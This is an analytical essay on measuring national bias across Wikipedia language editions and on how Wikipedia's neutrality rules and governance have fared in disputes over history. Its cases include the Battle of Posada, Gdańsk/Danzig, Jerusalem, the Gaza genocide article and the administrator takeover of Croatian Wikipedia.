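Citations are easier to compare across languages than facts. Citation overlap is the share of sources that different language editions have in common in their articles on a subject. Creanga and colleagues measured it for articles on the 1330 Battle of Posada, in which the army of Wallachia, a principality in what is now Romania, ambushed the king of Hungary. In February 2026, the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles had 119 citations between them, but only two sources appeared in more than one edition.

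The study also measured stance, meaning which side's version a citation supports. For each citation, software extracted the text within 300 characters of where the article mentioned the cited author or title. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled that text pro-Romanian (a "heroic defense"), pro-Hungarian (a "treacherous trap"), neutral or contested.

| Edition | Citations | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian | Neutral or contested |
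|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 45 | 91.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Hungarian | 52 | 23.1% | 25.0% | 51.9% |
| English | 22 | 31.8% | 0% | 68.2% |

The citation counts in this table are derived from the percentages and are the only whole numbers that match them and add up to 119. The Hungarian article had more references than the Romanian one, which contradicts the paper's argument that the Romanian article creates an "illusion of consensus" through a large body of one-sided references while the Hungarian article achieves balance with a smaller one. The English article's lean towards Romania is based on seven citations.

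The labels describe how Wikipedia used a source, not necessarily the source itself. A careful Hungarian monograph would count as pro-Romanian if the sentences around the footnote praised the Wallachian defence. So the 91.1% shows that the Romanian article gives the Romanian version nearly everywhere it cites something, but not that Romanian editors picked partisan historians.

To check the model's labels, two people labelled citations themselves without seeing its answers. One covered half of the Romanian and English citations, and the other covered all of the Hungarian ones. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80 for Romanian, 0.75 for English and 0.85 for Hungarian. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so agreement was good. But each citation had at most one human reader, and Creanga and colleagues concede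 that the readers, as native speakers, may share the national biases they were meant to detect. Adding a second reader from the other country would have strengthened the check.

The study's analysis of change over time is much weaker. It covers articles on the night attack of 1462 and the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940, when the USSR took the territory, most of which is now in Moldova, from Romania. Creanga and colleagues collected 29 versions of the articles, each as it stood on 1 January of 2005, 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2024. They had a model score each version from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more pro-Romanian accounts.

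On Bessarabia, the Romanian article's score fell from 76 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article's score moved between 30 and 65 for years and then jumped to 72, which would make it more pro-Romanian than the Romanian article. The Russian article barely mentioned Soviet deportations before 2024, when they appeared briefly. On the night attack, the Romanian article's score fell from 85 in 2020 to 72 in 2024, the Turkish article's fell from 70 to 65, and the English article's stayed at 70. The Turkish article scored 80 for emphasis on Vlad's cruelty, compared with 60 for the Romanian article.

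These scores probably don't measure how partisan an article is. The model gave each version a label, such as "Pro-Romanian", and a confidence between 0 and 1, which the researchers converted into the score. A fall from 85 to 72 may therefore mean only that the model was less confident in its label. The published prompt also included the language and year of each version, so the score for a Russian article from 2024 could partly reflect the model's assumptions about such articles. The kappa figures don't validate these scores, because nobody checked them by hand.

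The Bessarabia comparison is also flawed because it pairs articles on different subjects. The Romanian article, "Basarabia", is about the region, while the Russian one is about the region's "accession" to the USSR in 1940. An article covering centuries of history will naturally spend less of its text on that year.

Creanga and colleagues suggest that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They call this speculation when they report the result, but their abstract states as fact that the narratives respond to current geopolitics. They compare one version every four or five years, so the jump could equally be the work of a single editor in December 2023. The article's edit history would show which it was.

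### Why divergence does not show bias

Even if every number for Posada is right, the Romanian article could still be the fairer one. Under due weight, a figure of 91% could be too high, about right or too low, depending on what historians of the battle think. Creanga and colleagues didn't measure historians' views, and they say their numbers are not meant to settle what happened.

An even split of citations doesn't prove that an article is neutral either, since an article on Nanjing could have one by citing the Illusion School as often as the historians.

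Researchers need an outside standard to judge whether an account is biased. Johnson and colleagues say that no neutral body of knowledge exists for this purpose, so researchers have to choose a comparison and explain their choice. For historical topics, they suggest textbooks or encyclopedias written by experts, but these can also mislead. When researchers compared English Wikipedia's coverage of US politics with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s, the differences came mostly from Wikipedia's longer articles and wider range of topics rather than its tone. When history is contested, school textbooks are often part of the dispute, as they are over Nanjing.

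The other language editions are free and already matched by subject, but they are an unreliable baseline for neutrality because they can all lean the same way. In the 30 editions that Samoilenko and colleagues studied, the histories of most African countries concentrated on colonisation and decolonisation and had little on earlier centuries. The Democratic Republic of Congo was among the countries on which the editions agreed most, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of neutrality would have rated its articles among the most neutral.

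The most defensible baseline for a contested event is probably a short list of recent scholarly surveys by historians from each side and from countries with no stake in it. Researchers should choose the list before they read the Wikipedia articles, or they will find it hard not to pick historians who agree with the edition they already trust.

### Four reasons for a gap

Two editions can differ because their editors can't read the same books. Creanga and colleagues accept that this explains part of the low overlap on Posada, since Romanian editors cite historians who write in Romanian. They also cite Taylor, Proven and Areia (2025), who found that other editions use millions of sources that English Wikipedia doesn't. Two shared sources out of 119 may therefore be normal for these editions. Measuring the overlap on an undisputed event would help test this, but Creanga and colleagues only recommend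 it for future research.

A gap can also come from a shortage of editors. In a small edition, a fact is usually missing because nobody has got round to adding it. Van der Kruk's comparison is an easy way to check for this. If the edition's articles on similar events are equally thin, the omission is weak evidence of anyone's attitude.

Selection is a stronger explanation when editors had the sources and the time but still left something out. The Srebrenica articles are an example, because the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editors could read each other's work and often met on English Wikipedia. Selection needn't be hostile. The German chapter describes a study by Callahan and Herring (2011), who expected the English and Polish editions to flatter their own famous people and found only partial support. English articles about Americans had more on private lives and health, while Polish articles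 about Poles had more on professional achievements. Wikipedia's neutrality rule covers how to report a disputed point but gives editors little help in deciding which points to include.

The selection may also have happened in the published sources, before any editor was involved. Johnson and colleagues distinguish this bias from bias in how editors choose among sources. If Russian-language histories rarely mentioned the deportations from Bessarabia, a Russian article could omit them and still fairly summarize what its editors had read. Editors would need sources in other languages to correct that omission. If the histories did mention the deportations, the editors would be responsible for leaving them out, and the article would need different editing.

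Counts of years, reverts or shared citations cannot show whether a claim is false. An article can state something untrue with excellent footnotes, and two editions that copied the same mistake will agree. Finding a false claim requires checking it against the evidence, so it helps to sort the claims first.

### Measuring a single event

For one event, it makes sense to start with the cheap measures and use them to decide where to read closely.

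1. Find every article that covers the event in each edition, including any that editors split off from the main one. Save several versions from different months, so that the result doesn't depend on the state of an edit war on one particular day.
2. Choose two or three comparison events of similar age and importance that the same editions don't dispute, and put them through the same measurements.
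3. Compare titles, opening paragraphs, section headings, warning notices and length.
4. Take the list of claims from the sorting stage and record whether each article states the claim as fact, attributes it, contradicts it or leaves it out. If possible, use two readers for each language, at least one of them with no tie to that edition's country. A model can do the first pass.
5. Calculate the citation overlap, then look at where the unshared sources come from and how the articles use them.
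6. For each important difference, read the edit history and talk page to see whether anyone tried to close it and what happened.
7. Compare the articles with the scholarly baseline, and only then say which of them is biased.

This list omits the Jensen-Shannon divergence because it is more useful for a whole national history than for a single event. The controversy score is optional, but it can help identify the editions whose talk pages are worth reading.

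The result is suspect if the comparison events show the same gap or if it depends on very few items. In the English article on Posada, relabelling one citation would move the percentages by 4.5 points. Source ratings raise a similar problem because they usually cover only some of the sources cited. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of 29 million citations on English Wikipedia in which only 16.6% could be matched to a score for political leaning. The share would probably be lower for a history article that relies on books and archives, because such ratings mostly cover news outlets.

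Any score for tone can mislead. Software that rates text as positive or negative generally can't tell a neutral sentence about a death from a hostile sentence about something harmless, so an honest article on a massacre will score as more negative than one that leaves out the victims.

If a model scored the articles, it is best to have it score them again with the edition and date hidden where possible. A score that changes a lot depended more on those labels than on the text. Translating the articles into one language makes the edition easier to hide, although it can make loaded words more neutral. Johnson and colleagues also advise measuring in several ways and reporting all the results, including those that disagree. If the citations look one-sided but the list of claims shows that both articles state the same facts, the claims are the better guide to what readers will learn.

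## Encyclopedia rules tested on disputes over history

To end arguments about the past, Wikipedia's editors have written general principles, voted on what to call a city, frozen a paragraph for three years, prohibited weak sources, and banned other editors. They did most of this in public, so it is possible to see which rules ended an argument, for how long, and what drawbacks they had. Nearly all the evidence comes from English Wikipedia, where people from both sides of a national dispute tend to meet.

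### Attribution and due weight

Neutrality was the first policy written for English Wikipedia, in February 2001, according to Risker's *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*. Its main tools are attribution, which lets editors include almost any view, and due weight, which removes or shrinks most of them. Editors therefore appeal to attribution to get a claim into an article and to due weight to keep it out. The policy works best when editors already agree about which sources are reliable, which they often don't in a bitter dispute.

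English Wikipedia's editors gradually came to favor due weight. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson compared successive versions of articles on pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and other fringe subjects. Early versions often presented the fringe view as one side of a real debate, while later versions were much more likely to describe it as false in the encyclopedia's own voice.

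Steinsson attributes this to which editors stayed. The early rules were ambiguous, and editors who wanted to keep fringe claims out won some of the first disputes over what the rules meant. Many of their opponents then gave up or were forced out by other editors. That made later disputes easier to win, and the strict reading of the rules became the normal one.

The result has lasted, and it is a good one when the dispute is over denial of a documented massacre. But editors can also leave because they keep losing arguments over a question that historians still consider open, and those who remain will agree with each other just as much. Steinsson studied subjects on which one side was plainly wrong, so the findings don't show that the same process improves articles on national history.

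### Gdańsk or Danzig

The Baltic port of Gdańsk, now in Poland, was for long periods a German-speaking city called Danzig. Wikipedia editors spent years changing one name to the other. The Signpost's *Gdansk or Danzig* (2005) called this arguably the site's largest and longest-running content dispute, partly because an edit war over one town would spread to others that had changed hands between Germany and Poland.

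In February 2005 a few editors organized a vote with ten questions. Six of them asked about the city's name in different periods, divided by who controlled it at the time. About 100 people had voted when it closed on 4 March, and The Signpost reported large majorities for most periods:

| Period | Name | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1308 | Gdańsk | large majority |
| 1308–1466 | Danzig | large majority |
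| 1466–1793 | Danzig | slim majority |
| 1793–1945 | Danzig | large majority |
| After 1945 | Gdańsk | large majority |

The close vote concerned the centuries when the city was under Polish overlordship but remained culturally German. A majority chose Danzig, the usual name in English-language history books.

Voters also agreed that the first mention of either name should give the other in brackets. In biographies, the choice of name depends on the person instead of the period, so an article about someone "clearly Polish" uses Gdańsk and one about someone "clearly German" uses Danzig. To enforce these rules, voters exempted corrections of the name from the three-revert rule, which limits how often one editor may undo others' changes to a page in a day. Any other change in the same edit still counts towards the limit.

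The rules have lasted more than 21 years, and editors can post a notice listing them on the talk page of any affected article. Nobody seems to have measured how consistently articles follow them. The word "clearly" leaves some biographies open to argument, such as that of Johannes Hevelius, a seventeenth-century astronomer who spoke German and was a subject of the Polish king.

This question was easier to settle by vote than most, because no document could prove either name right and editors needed only a rule that people could apply without thinking about it. Dividing the question by period let each side have its name somewhere, and the brackets ensured that readers always saw both. The result was somewhat arbitrary, since a few votes in 2005 settled the name for 327 years of the city's history. Voting would be a bad way to decide a death toll, because a majority of editors can be wrong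 about how many people died.

### A binding decision on Jerusalem

Editors of the Jerusalem article argued for years over whether its opening should call the city the capital of Israel. In December 2012 the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that usually rules on editors' behaviour rather than content, told them to hold one structured discussion. The result would be binding for three years.

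Editors proposed several drafts, and in mid-2013 a panel of uninvolved editors judged which had the most support. In the winning version, Israelis and Palestinians both claim Jerusalem as their capital, Israel has its main government institutions there, and neither claim has wide international recognition.

The ban on reopening the question expired in 2016. The American decision to recognize Jerusalem as Israel's capital set off another argument in December 2017, but the article kept much the same wording for years afterwards. The wording probably lasted because people who disagreed about the word "capital" could accept each part of it. It attributes the two claims, states the location of the institutions as fact, and reports recognition separately.

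The freeze gave everyone a rest, but only after many volunteers had worked for months. It could also have kept a mistake in place for three years. That risk is small when the facts change slowly, but much larger during a war, when new evidence arrives every week.

### Stricter sources and fewer editors

Wikipedia can also raise the standard of evidence for one topic. Johnson and colleagues note that English Wikipedia has long required better sources for medical claims than for most others. In 2019 the Arbitration Committee set a similar rule for articles on Polish history during the Second World War, limiting their sources largely to peer-reviewed journals, academic books and publications by reputable institutions.

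This rule quickly removes a lot of poor material. But an editor can still cite only the scholars who suit one side, or misreport what a good book says, and the committee had to open another case on Polish-Jewish history in 2023. Where scholarship is scarce, as in a small language or on a massacre that few academics have studied, the rule may also exclude most of what anyone has written.

Other rules restrict who can edit. On sensitive subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the war in Ukraine, people need an account more than thirty days old and more than 500 edits before they can change an article, as the Columbia Journalism Review explains. This keeps out vandals and makes throwaway accounts less useful, but it does little to stop committed partisans, who are the most likely to make 500 edits.

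The committee has therefore also sanctioned individual editors. In January 2025 it banned eight editors from the Israeli-Palestinian topic, six broadly pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israeli, citing their conduct rather than their views. It also created a "balanced editing restriction", under which an editor may make no more than a third of their edits on the conflict. In April it banned two people from the whole site for misconduct elsewhere online. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025), the committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier on a Wikipedia channel in the chat server of Tech for Palestine, an activist group.

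These bans haven't calmed the dispute. *Damage Done*, published in October 2026 by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organization, complains that nobody has reviewed the banned editors' work. A month later, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* took the opposite side, describing twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia. Both groups are parties to the dispute. English Wikipedia's editors declared the ADL generally unreliable on the conflict in 2024, and Tech for Palestine hosted the channel in the dossier. Still, the ADL has identified a real limit of bans, which stop a person from editing but leave that person's sentences in the article.

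### Warning tags

A measure that takes much less work is the warning tag, a box at the top of an article telling readers that somebody disputes its neutrality. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018) tested these tags in *Mind Your POV* by counting words from several lists associated with biased language and comparing the trend in each article before and after an editor tagged it.

Biased language in the articles fell significantly after the tag appeared. The researchers then looked at individual editors whose work others had corrected for neutrality, or who had discussed neutrality on talk pages. Those editors kept using the words on most of the lists, including Wikipedia's own "words to watch", about as often as before.

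Word lists can detect words like "heroic" and "so-called" but not the omission of a massacre, so the study is good evidence that tags improve tone but very weak evidence about due weight. The result for editors may matter more to someone running a model, because correcting individual answers could leave the model just as likely to write the next one badly.

### Whether mixed groups write fairer articles

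Every restriction on who may edit is based on the assumption that the remaining editors will do better. There is some evidence about which groups do well, but most of it concerns American politics.

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from how much they had contributed to conservative and liberal articles, and checked the method with a survey. Balanced groups of politically opposed editors produced higher-quality articles than like-minded groups did. The effect was strongest for politics but also appeared for social issues and science. The mixed groups had longer debates, kept closer to the substance, and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

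Quality here meant an automated estimate of the grade Wikipedians would give an article. That grade depends heavily on features such as length, structure and references, so a thorough article can score well even if it is slanted. The groups were also self-selected, and people willing to work with opponents for months may be better editors to begin with.

*Open Content, Linus' Law, and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2016) measured slant more directly, by checking whether articles on US politics used phrases typical of Democratic or Republican members of Congress. Articles with more contributors were more neutral, but most articles attracted little attention and stayed close to the slant of their first version.

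These studies support having opponents edit the same page and giving them rules they can cite in their arguments. They also show a drawback of the 500-edit requirement, which reduces the number of contributors and may exclude people from one side more than the other. The studies suggest that separate language editions are at a disadvantage because a Japanese and a Chinese editor are much more likely to meet on English Wikipedia than on the Japanese or Chinese edition.

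### The Gaza genocide article

Editors tried most of these rules on English Wikipedia's article about genocide in Gaza while the events were still going on. An editor created it under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" on 29 December 2023, less than three months after Hamas attacked Israel, killing more than 1,100 people, and Israel began its campaign in Gaza. Within a week of the article's creation, an administrator had applied the 500-edit restriction.

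On 3 May 2024 Wikipedia editors began discussing three new titles for the article they eventually called "Gaza genocide". Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article "Gaza Genocide"* (2024) reports that 32 people supported that title, 26 supported "Gaza genocide accusation" and 23 supported "Gaza genocide question". Some backed more than one option, and Joe Roe, the archaeologist and editor who judged the discussion, later put the split at about 31 to 27 in favour of "Gaza genocide" over the other two.

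Wikipedia asks the person closing a discussion to weigh the arguments, not just count comments. Roe, who closed this one, gave less weight to comments that simply said there was no genocide, because they cited no policy. In July Roe found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide".

Supporters of that title had argued that it was the most common term in reliable sources. They also argued that using a phrase as a title doesn't mean endorsing it, since Wikipedia has an article called "Extraterrestrial life" without claiming that any exists. Opponents replied that an unqualified accusation in a title isn't neutral while experts disagree. Both sides could have used a poll of Middle East scholars that came up in the discussion. A third of the scholars called Israel's actions genocide, and another 41% chose "major war crimes akin to genocide".

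When the title changed, the article's opening sentence still attributed the claim, saying that experts, governments and others had accused Israel of genocide. By November 2025 it described the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". This was a bigger step than changing the title, and the argument about extraterrestrial life couldn't justify it, because the new sentence does make the claim.

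The better justification was that several important bodies had since concluded that Israel was committing genocide. *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), a letter from the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) and more than 40 other groups, lists them. Amnesty International reached that conclusion in December 2024, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem in July 2025, the International Association of Genocide Scholars in August, and a UN commission of inquiry in September. Editors also held formal discussions of the opening, and in the latest, shortly before November, about two-thirds reportedly favoured dropping the attribution.

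On 2 November 2025, Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wrote on the article's talk page that the article stated a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's voice, which broke the neutrality policy and needed immediate correction. In a CNN interview broadcast the next day, he called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time". An administrator had already locked the page on 28 October, although some news outlets first reported that Wales was responsible for the lock.

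Wales proposed an opening stating that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the characterization of Israel's actions as genocide, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*. He also asked editors to separate reporting on conduct and casualties from the legal label.

Editors mostly objected. One replied that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion and that treating it as careless was a "bad faith read of the community." Another asked why Wikipedia should give partisan governments the same weight as largely impartial UN and human rights scholars. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." The exchange appears in an unfinished draft for The Signpost. Wales later warned that the draft might misrepresent those views, though the statements quoted here come from the talk page and the interview.

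**The case for attribution.** The legal definition depends on intent, the most disputed part of the charge, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled on it. Someone can accept the evidence about bombing and starvation but still reject the label. Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, has done so while accusing Israel of war crimes. Attribution would leave all of this evidence in the article, along with the findings of UN bodies. The neutrality policy says that editors can't override it by consensus, which is a sensible safeguard when voters are self-selected. One editor told Jewish Journal that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is".

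**The case for Wikipedia's own voice.** Due weight depends on reliable sources, and a government accused of genocide is a reliable source only for its own position. Accused governments almost always deny the charge, and their allies often back the denial. If such denials were enough to require attribution, Wikipedia would have to attribute the Armenian genocide as well. Wales's proposed sentence also makes an expert finding look like mere opinion, because readers couldn't tell from "described or rejected" which way most specialists lean.

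CAIR and its co-signatories go further and compare Wales's approach to giving flat-earthers a platform. That comparison is too strong, since some academics who study genocide or international law reject the label. The letter's list also needs some care because it includes Human Rights Watch, which used the narrower phrase "acts of genocide", and the advocacy group DAWN, which itself signed the letter. The signatories also complain that Wales received a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. The award may be a reason to want other people to make the decision, but it doesn't show that the objection was wrong.

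Wales had good reason to object to the first sentence using "intentional" without attribution, but the proposed replacement would have created a false balance. An opening modeled on the Jerusalem paragraph could state the killing, hunger and destruction as fact, then say that a UN commission and most of the genocide scholars who have taken a position call it genocide. It could add that Israel rejects this and that the court has yet to rule. The article can also report the division of scholarly opinion as a fact, without counting how many governments take each side.

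In November 2026, the article still had the same title and unattributed opening. Later in the introduction, it reported that Israel and its supporters rejected the label, and it described a growing scholarly consensus that some academics and countries disputed. That month, the International Court of Justice held a state liable for genocide for the first time, in the case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, but it had not decided South Africa's case against Israel.

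Wales's intervention did not change the sentence, but the dispute damaged trust in the process, and not only among his critics. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, had also said the article took one side. Bri and Smallbones report in *Battle for a soul* that when editors banned Sanger from the site in June 2026, the *New York Post* cited the ban as evidence that fanatical factions controlled Wikipedia, especially on Israel.

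### Different policies and a proposed global standard

Other language editions need not follow any of these decisions, and many have no detailed neutrality policy. The figure of 126 editions with an NPOV page is rough, because Johnson and colleagues counted pages whose titles correspond to the English policy's. Their count may miss an edition that covers neutrality in a general page of rules, and it would include one that translated the policy years ago and then ignored it. Risker writes that younger editions often have no written policy, or just link to another edition's, usually the long and complicated English one.

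Communities also differ about what neutrality permits. On 23 December 2023 Arabic Wikipedia changed its logo to the colours of the Palestinian flag and suspended editing for a day in protest at the war in Gaza. Supporters called this solidarity, while some Israeli users said it broke the site's neutrality rule.

In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group of editors, trustees, researchers and advisers to explore common standards for neutrality policies. It was the first time the Foundation had tried to lead a review of a core content policy across all languages, according to JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies*. Some editors worried about their independence. One argued that having many self-governing editions makes Wikipedia harder to take over, and that central control would give anyone seeking influence a single target. This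 is a serious objection, though a small edition left alone can also be taken over by one faction, as the Croatian edition was.

*Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), published by the University of Technology Sydney, raises a related complaint from academics, that the Foundation had begun telling researchers how to study neutrality and interpret their results. The target appears to be the guide by Johnson and colleagues. Their practical advice is mostly sound, but most of them work for the Foundation and are telling others how to assess its product.

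The working group's proposal appeared in June 2026 and is a few sentences long. Under it, articles should be "impartial and objective", reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources, and summarize the information and points of view found there. The standard is "not negotiable", and editors can't override it by consensus. Each edition can write its own policy, add neutrality to its editing guidelines, or refer to the standard, and English Wikipedia would not have to change anything.

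A short text that translates easily is probably more useful to an edition with a dozen active editors than a copy of the English policy. But this one leaves out due weight and attribution, the two parts of the English policy that matter most in disputes about history. It asks articles to reflect the "range" of knowledge but never says that coverage should be proportionate, so a determined editor could use it to defend equal space for a fringe account.

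The ban on overriding neutrality by consensus is also hard to apply. One commenter pointed out that editors would still have to rely on consensus to decide what neutrality requires in a given article. This problem had already come up in the Gaza dispute, when Wales quoted almost the same clause from the English policy and the other editors thought their version was the one that complied.

The consultation opened on 17 June 2026 and was due to close on 15 July. The Foundation does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December, so the text is best treated as a proposal.

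| Rule | Test | Result | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution and due weight | Fringe subjects; Gaza genocide article | Lasting shift against fringe views; Gaza wording still disputed | Depends on agreement about sources; losing editors leave |
| Higher source requirements | Polish history in the Second World War | Excluded weak sources, but a second case followed | Little left to cite where scholarship is scarce |
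| Fixed naming rule | Gdańsk/Danzig, 2005 | In place after 21 years; compliance unmeasured | Arbitrary in close cases; unsuitable for facts |
| Binding decision with a ban on reopening | Jerusalem, 2013 | Wording outlasted the three-year ban | Months of work; could freeze an error |
| Restrictions on who may edit | Israeli-Palestinian conflict | Less casual disruption; organized disputes continue | Fewer contributors; banned editors' text remains |
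| Warning tags | Tagged articles on English Wikipedia | Less biased wording in articles, little change in editors' habits | Evidence covers tone, not omissions |
| Short global standard | Consultation, June–July 2026 | No announced outcome | Omits due weight and attribution |

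## Who applies the rules: volunteers, a state or a company

The volunteers of each Wikipedia edition interpret neutrality for themselves and choose the administrators who can block editors and lock pages. On English Wikipedia, somebody usually objects when an administrator applies a rule unfairly. On smaller editions, there may be nobody who objects, and people who copy Wikipedia's text into another encyclopedia don't have to keep its editors.

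### Croatian Wikipedia

The Ustaša, a Croatian fascist movement, ruled a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac. More than 83,000 people died there, most of them Serbs, Roma and Jews, according to Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*. Yet in 2018 Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac called it a labour camp. One of the article's main sources was a book by Igor Vukić, whose association holds that about 1,500 people died in the camp under the Ustaša, mostly of illness. Editors cited newspaper reviews of the book and gave no page numbers.

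The article had footnotes and reported more than one view, so a casual reader could have thought it neutral. But it gave equal weight to academic estimates of the dead and the much lower figures of known deniers, as Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) note in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*. Administrators also defended an earlier label, *sabirni logor* ("collection camp"), by saying that the Ustaša had used it. The Ustaša's use of the term is worth reporting, but it is a very poor reason for the article to adopt it.

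Other articles had similar problems. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists examples from an assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation published in 2021. Editors had claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. They had also tried to introduce "neutral" views of Ustaša leaders involved in mass killings.

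To find out how this happened, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, most of them editors of the Croatian or Serbian edition or volunteers who work across many editions. The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, that group's leader was almost the only active "bureaucrat", Wikipedia's title for someone who can appoint and remove administrators. Another administrator built a loyal following, coordinated it in private Discord and Telegram channels, and installed friends in important posts.

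Two of those friends became checkusers, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts and would normally catch anyone running several. One of them eventually fabricated IP data, according to a volunteer who had worked on similar cases. The group also used fake accounts to rig elections for administrator.

Once in control, the group could use Wikipedia's own rules against its critics. One interviewee remembered an administrator citing a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another said that administrators repeatedly deleted edits on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. Car and Šobota (2025) call this "process manipulation" in an article whose abstract appears in Bayer and Bri's research newsletter, *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. Speaking about the study in *Disinformation,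 Platform Governance, and Critical Information Literacy*, Šobota (2026) adds that administrators rejected edits because of how the citations were formatted, or falsely claimed that sources were missing.

Any one of these decisions could look like ordinary enforcement. Only someone who checked whether administrators held edits they liked to the same standard would notice the slant, and few people have time for that. Critics also had nowhere to complain within Croatian Wikipedia, which had no written policy on blocking and whose page about administrators gave no procedure for removing one.

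Removing the group took more than ten years. Editors began complaining around 2007, as Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia*. In September 2013 the story made the front page of a national newspaper, and Croatia's education minister told students not to use the site. Other Croatian editors tried several times to regain control and failed. In November 2020, volunteers held a public discussion on Meta, the site where Wikipedians deal with matters affecting all editions, and banned the group's leader, known as Kubura, from every Wikimedia project.

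The Foundation was only planning its assessment while the volunteers were discussing Kubura, although The Record's headline credits Wikimedia with the ban. The outside expert who wrote the assessment began work in February 2021, after the ban. The expert called the long failure to resolve the case a sign of "significant weakness" in how the wider Wikimedia community governs itself. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

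The expert put much of the blame on a 2003 decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside the Serbo-Croatian one. The split let editors sort themselves by nationality and politics. The report recommended that the editions choose administrators together and look into merging.

Kharazian and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because Serbian Wikipedia came out of the same split and no group took it over. One of its founders described giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. This produced a mixed leadership, which another editor remembered as half liberal and half right-wing. Serbian Wikipedia also had written procedures for removing administrators, and only people with established accounts could vote on removals, which made fake accounts less useful. A local Wikimedia association brought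 in outside attention. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were probably less attractive targets, because they lacked the Croatian and Serbian editions' combination of a large audience and a receptive nationalist community.

This account is plausible, but it depends on people's memories of two editions. Serbian Wikipedia also had more active editors, about 318 a month against 181, which could explain some of the difference. Avoiding a takeover doesn't make the articles accurate. The 2021 assessment pointed to possible far-right editing on the Serbian edition too, and its Srebrenica article was the one that opened with warning notices. The difference may be that editors on Serbian Wikipedia could post such a warning and keep it there.

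Croatian Wikipedia is the best-known case of its kind but probably not the only one. Kharazian and colleagues describe complaints about fake accounts, abusive blocks and private chats on Azerbaijani Wikipedia, and about revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide. A public discussion there ended in 2019 with one administrator removed, but the volunteer who posted the last update acknowledged that deeper problems remained.

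### Polish-Jewish history on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has far more editors and a working system of appeals, but historians have still accused it of protecting a nationalist account. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a small group of long-standing editors had protected such an account in articles on Poland. The two historians objected to claims that exaggerated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis, blamed Jews for their own persecution, and portrayed them as helping communists betray Poles, according to quotations in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an encyclopedia entry about the Croatian edition.

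Editors whom Grabowski and Klein had named rejected the charge, saying the historians had misread the editing record and relied too heavily on a banned user who had harassed the editors. Such a user could still be right about an article, so the reply is a reason to check the individual examples rather than dismiss them.

The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative and ruled in May 2023. It banned several editors from the topic and strengthened the source rule it had set in 2019. If someone removes a source that falls short of that rule, nobody may put it back without first getting agreement.

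As usual, the committee ruled on editors' behaviour and not on content. Misrepresenting a source counts as misbehaviour, but proving it may require someone who has read the source, which is often a book in Polish. This makes it much harder to stop a polite editor who distorts a respectable monograph than a rude one who cites a blog.

The historians wanted the Wikimedia Foundation to intervene, citing Croatian Wikipedia as a place where it had done so with excellent results. But volunteers there had already banned Kubura, so the historians gave the Foundation too much credit. The better lesson from the Croatian case is that people outside the local group need the power to act. English Wikipedia had a committee with that power, and an article in an academic journal was enough to make it investigate. But the historians complained afterwards that editors had corrected only a handful of the distortions.

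### Ruwiki

Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki in June 2023 as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors follow Russian law, and they changed the copied articles to comply with it. In an abstract that Bayer and Bri reprint, researchers describe the site as backed by the Russian government.

The Soviet Union did something similar with a printed encyclopedia. After Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former security chief, fell from power in 1953, the publishers of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers replacement pages on subjects such as the Bering Sea and told them to cut out the entry on Beria. Those subscribers at least knew that an entry had been removed, while a reader of Ruwiki sees what looks like a complete article and would have to open its history, or compare it with Russian Wikipedia, to notice a change.

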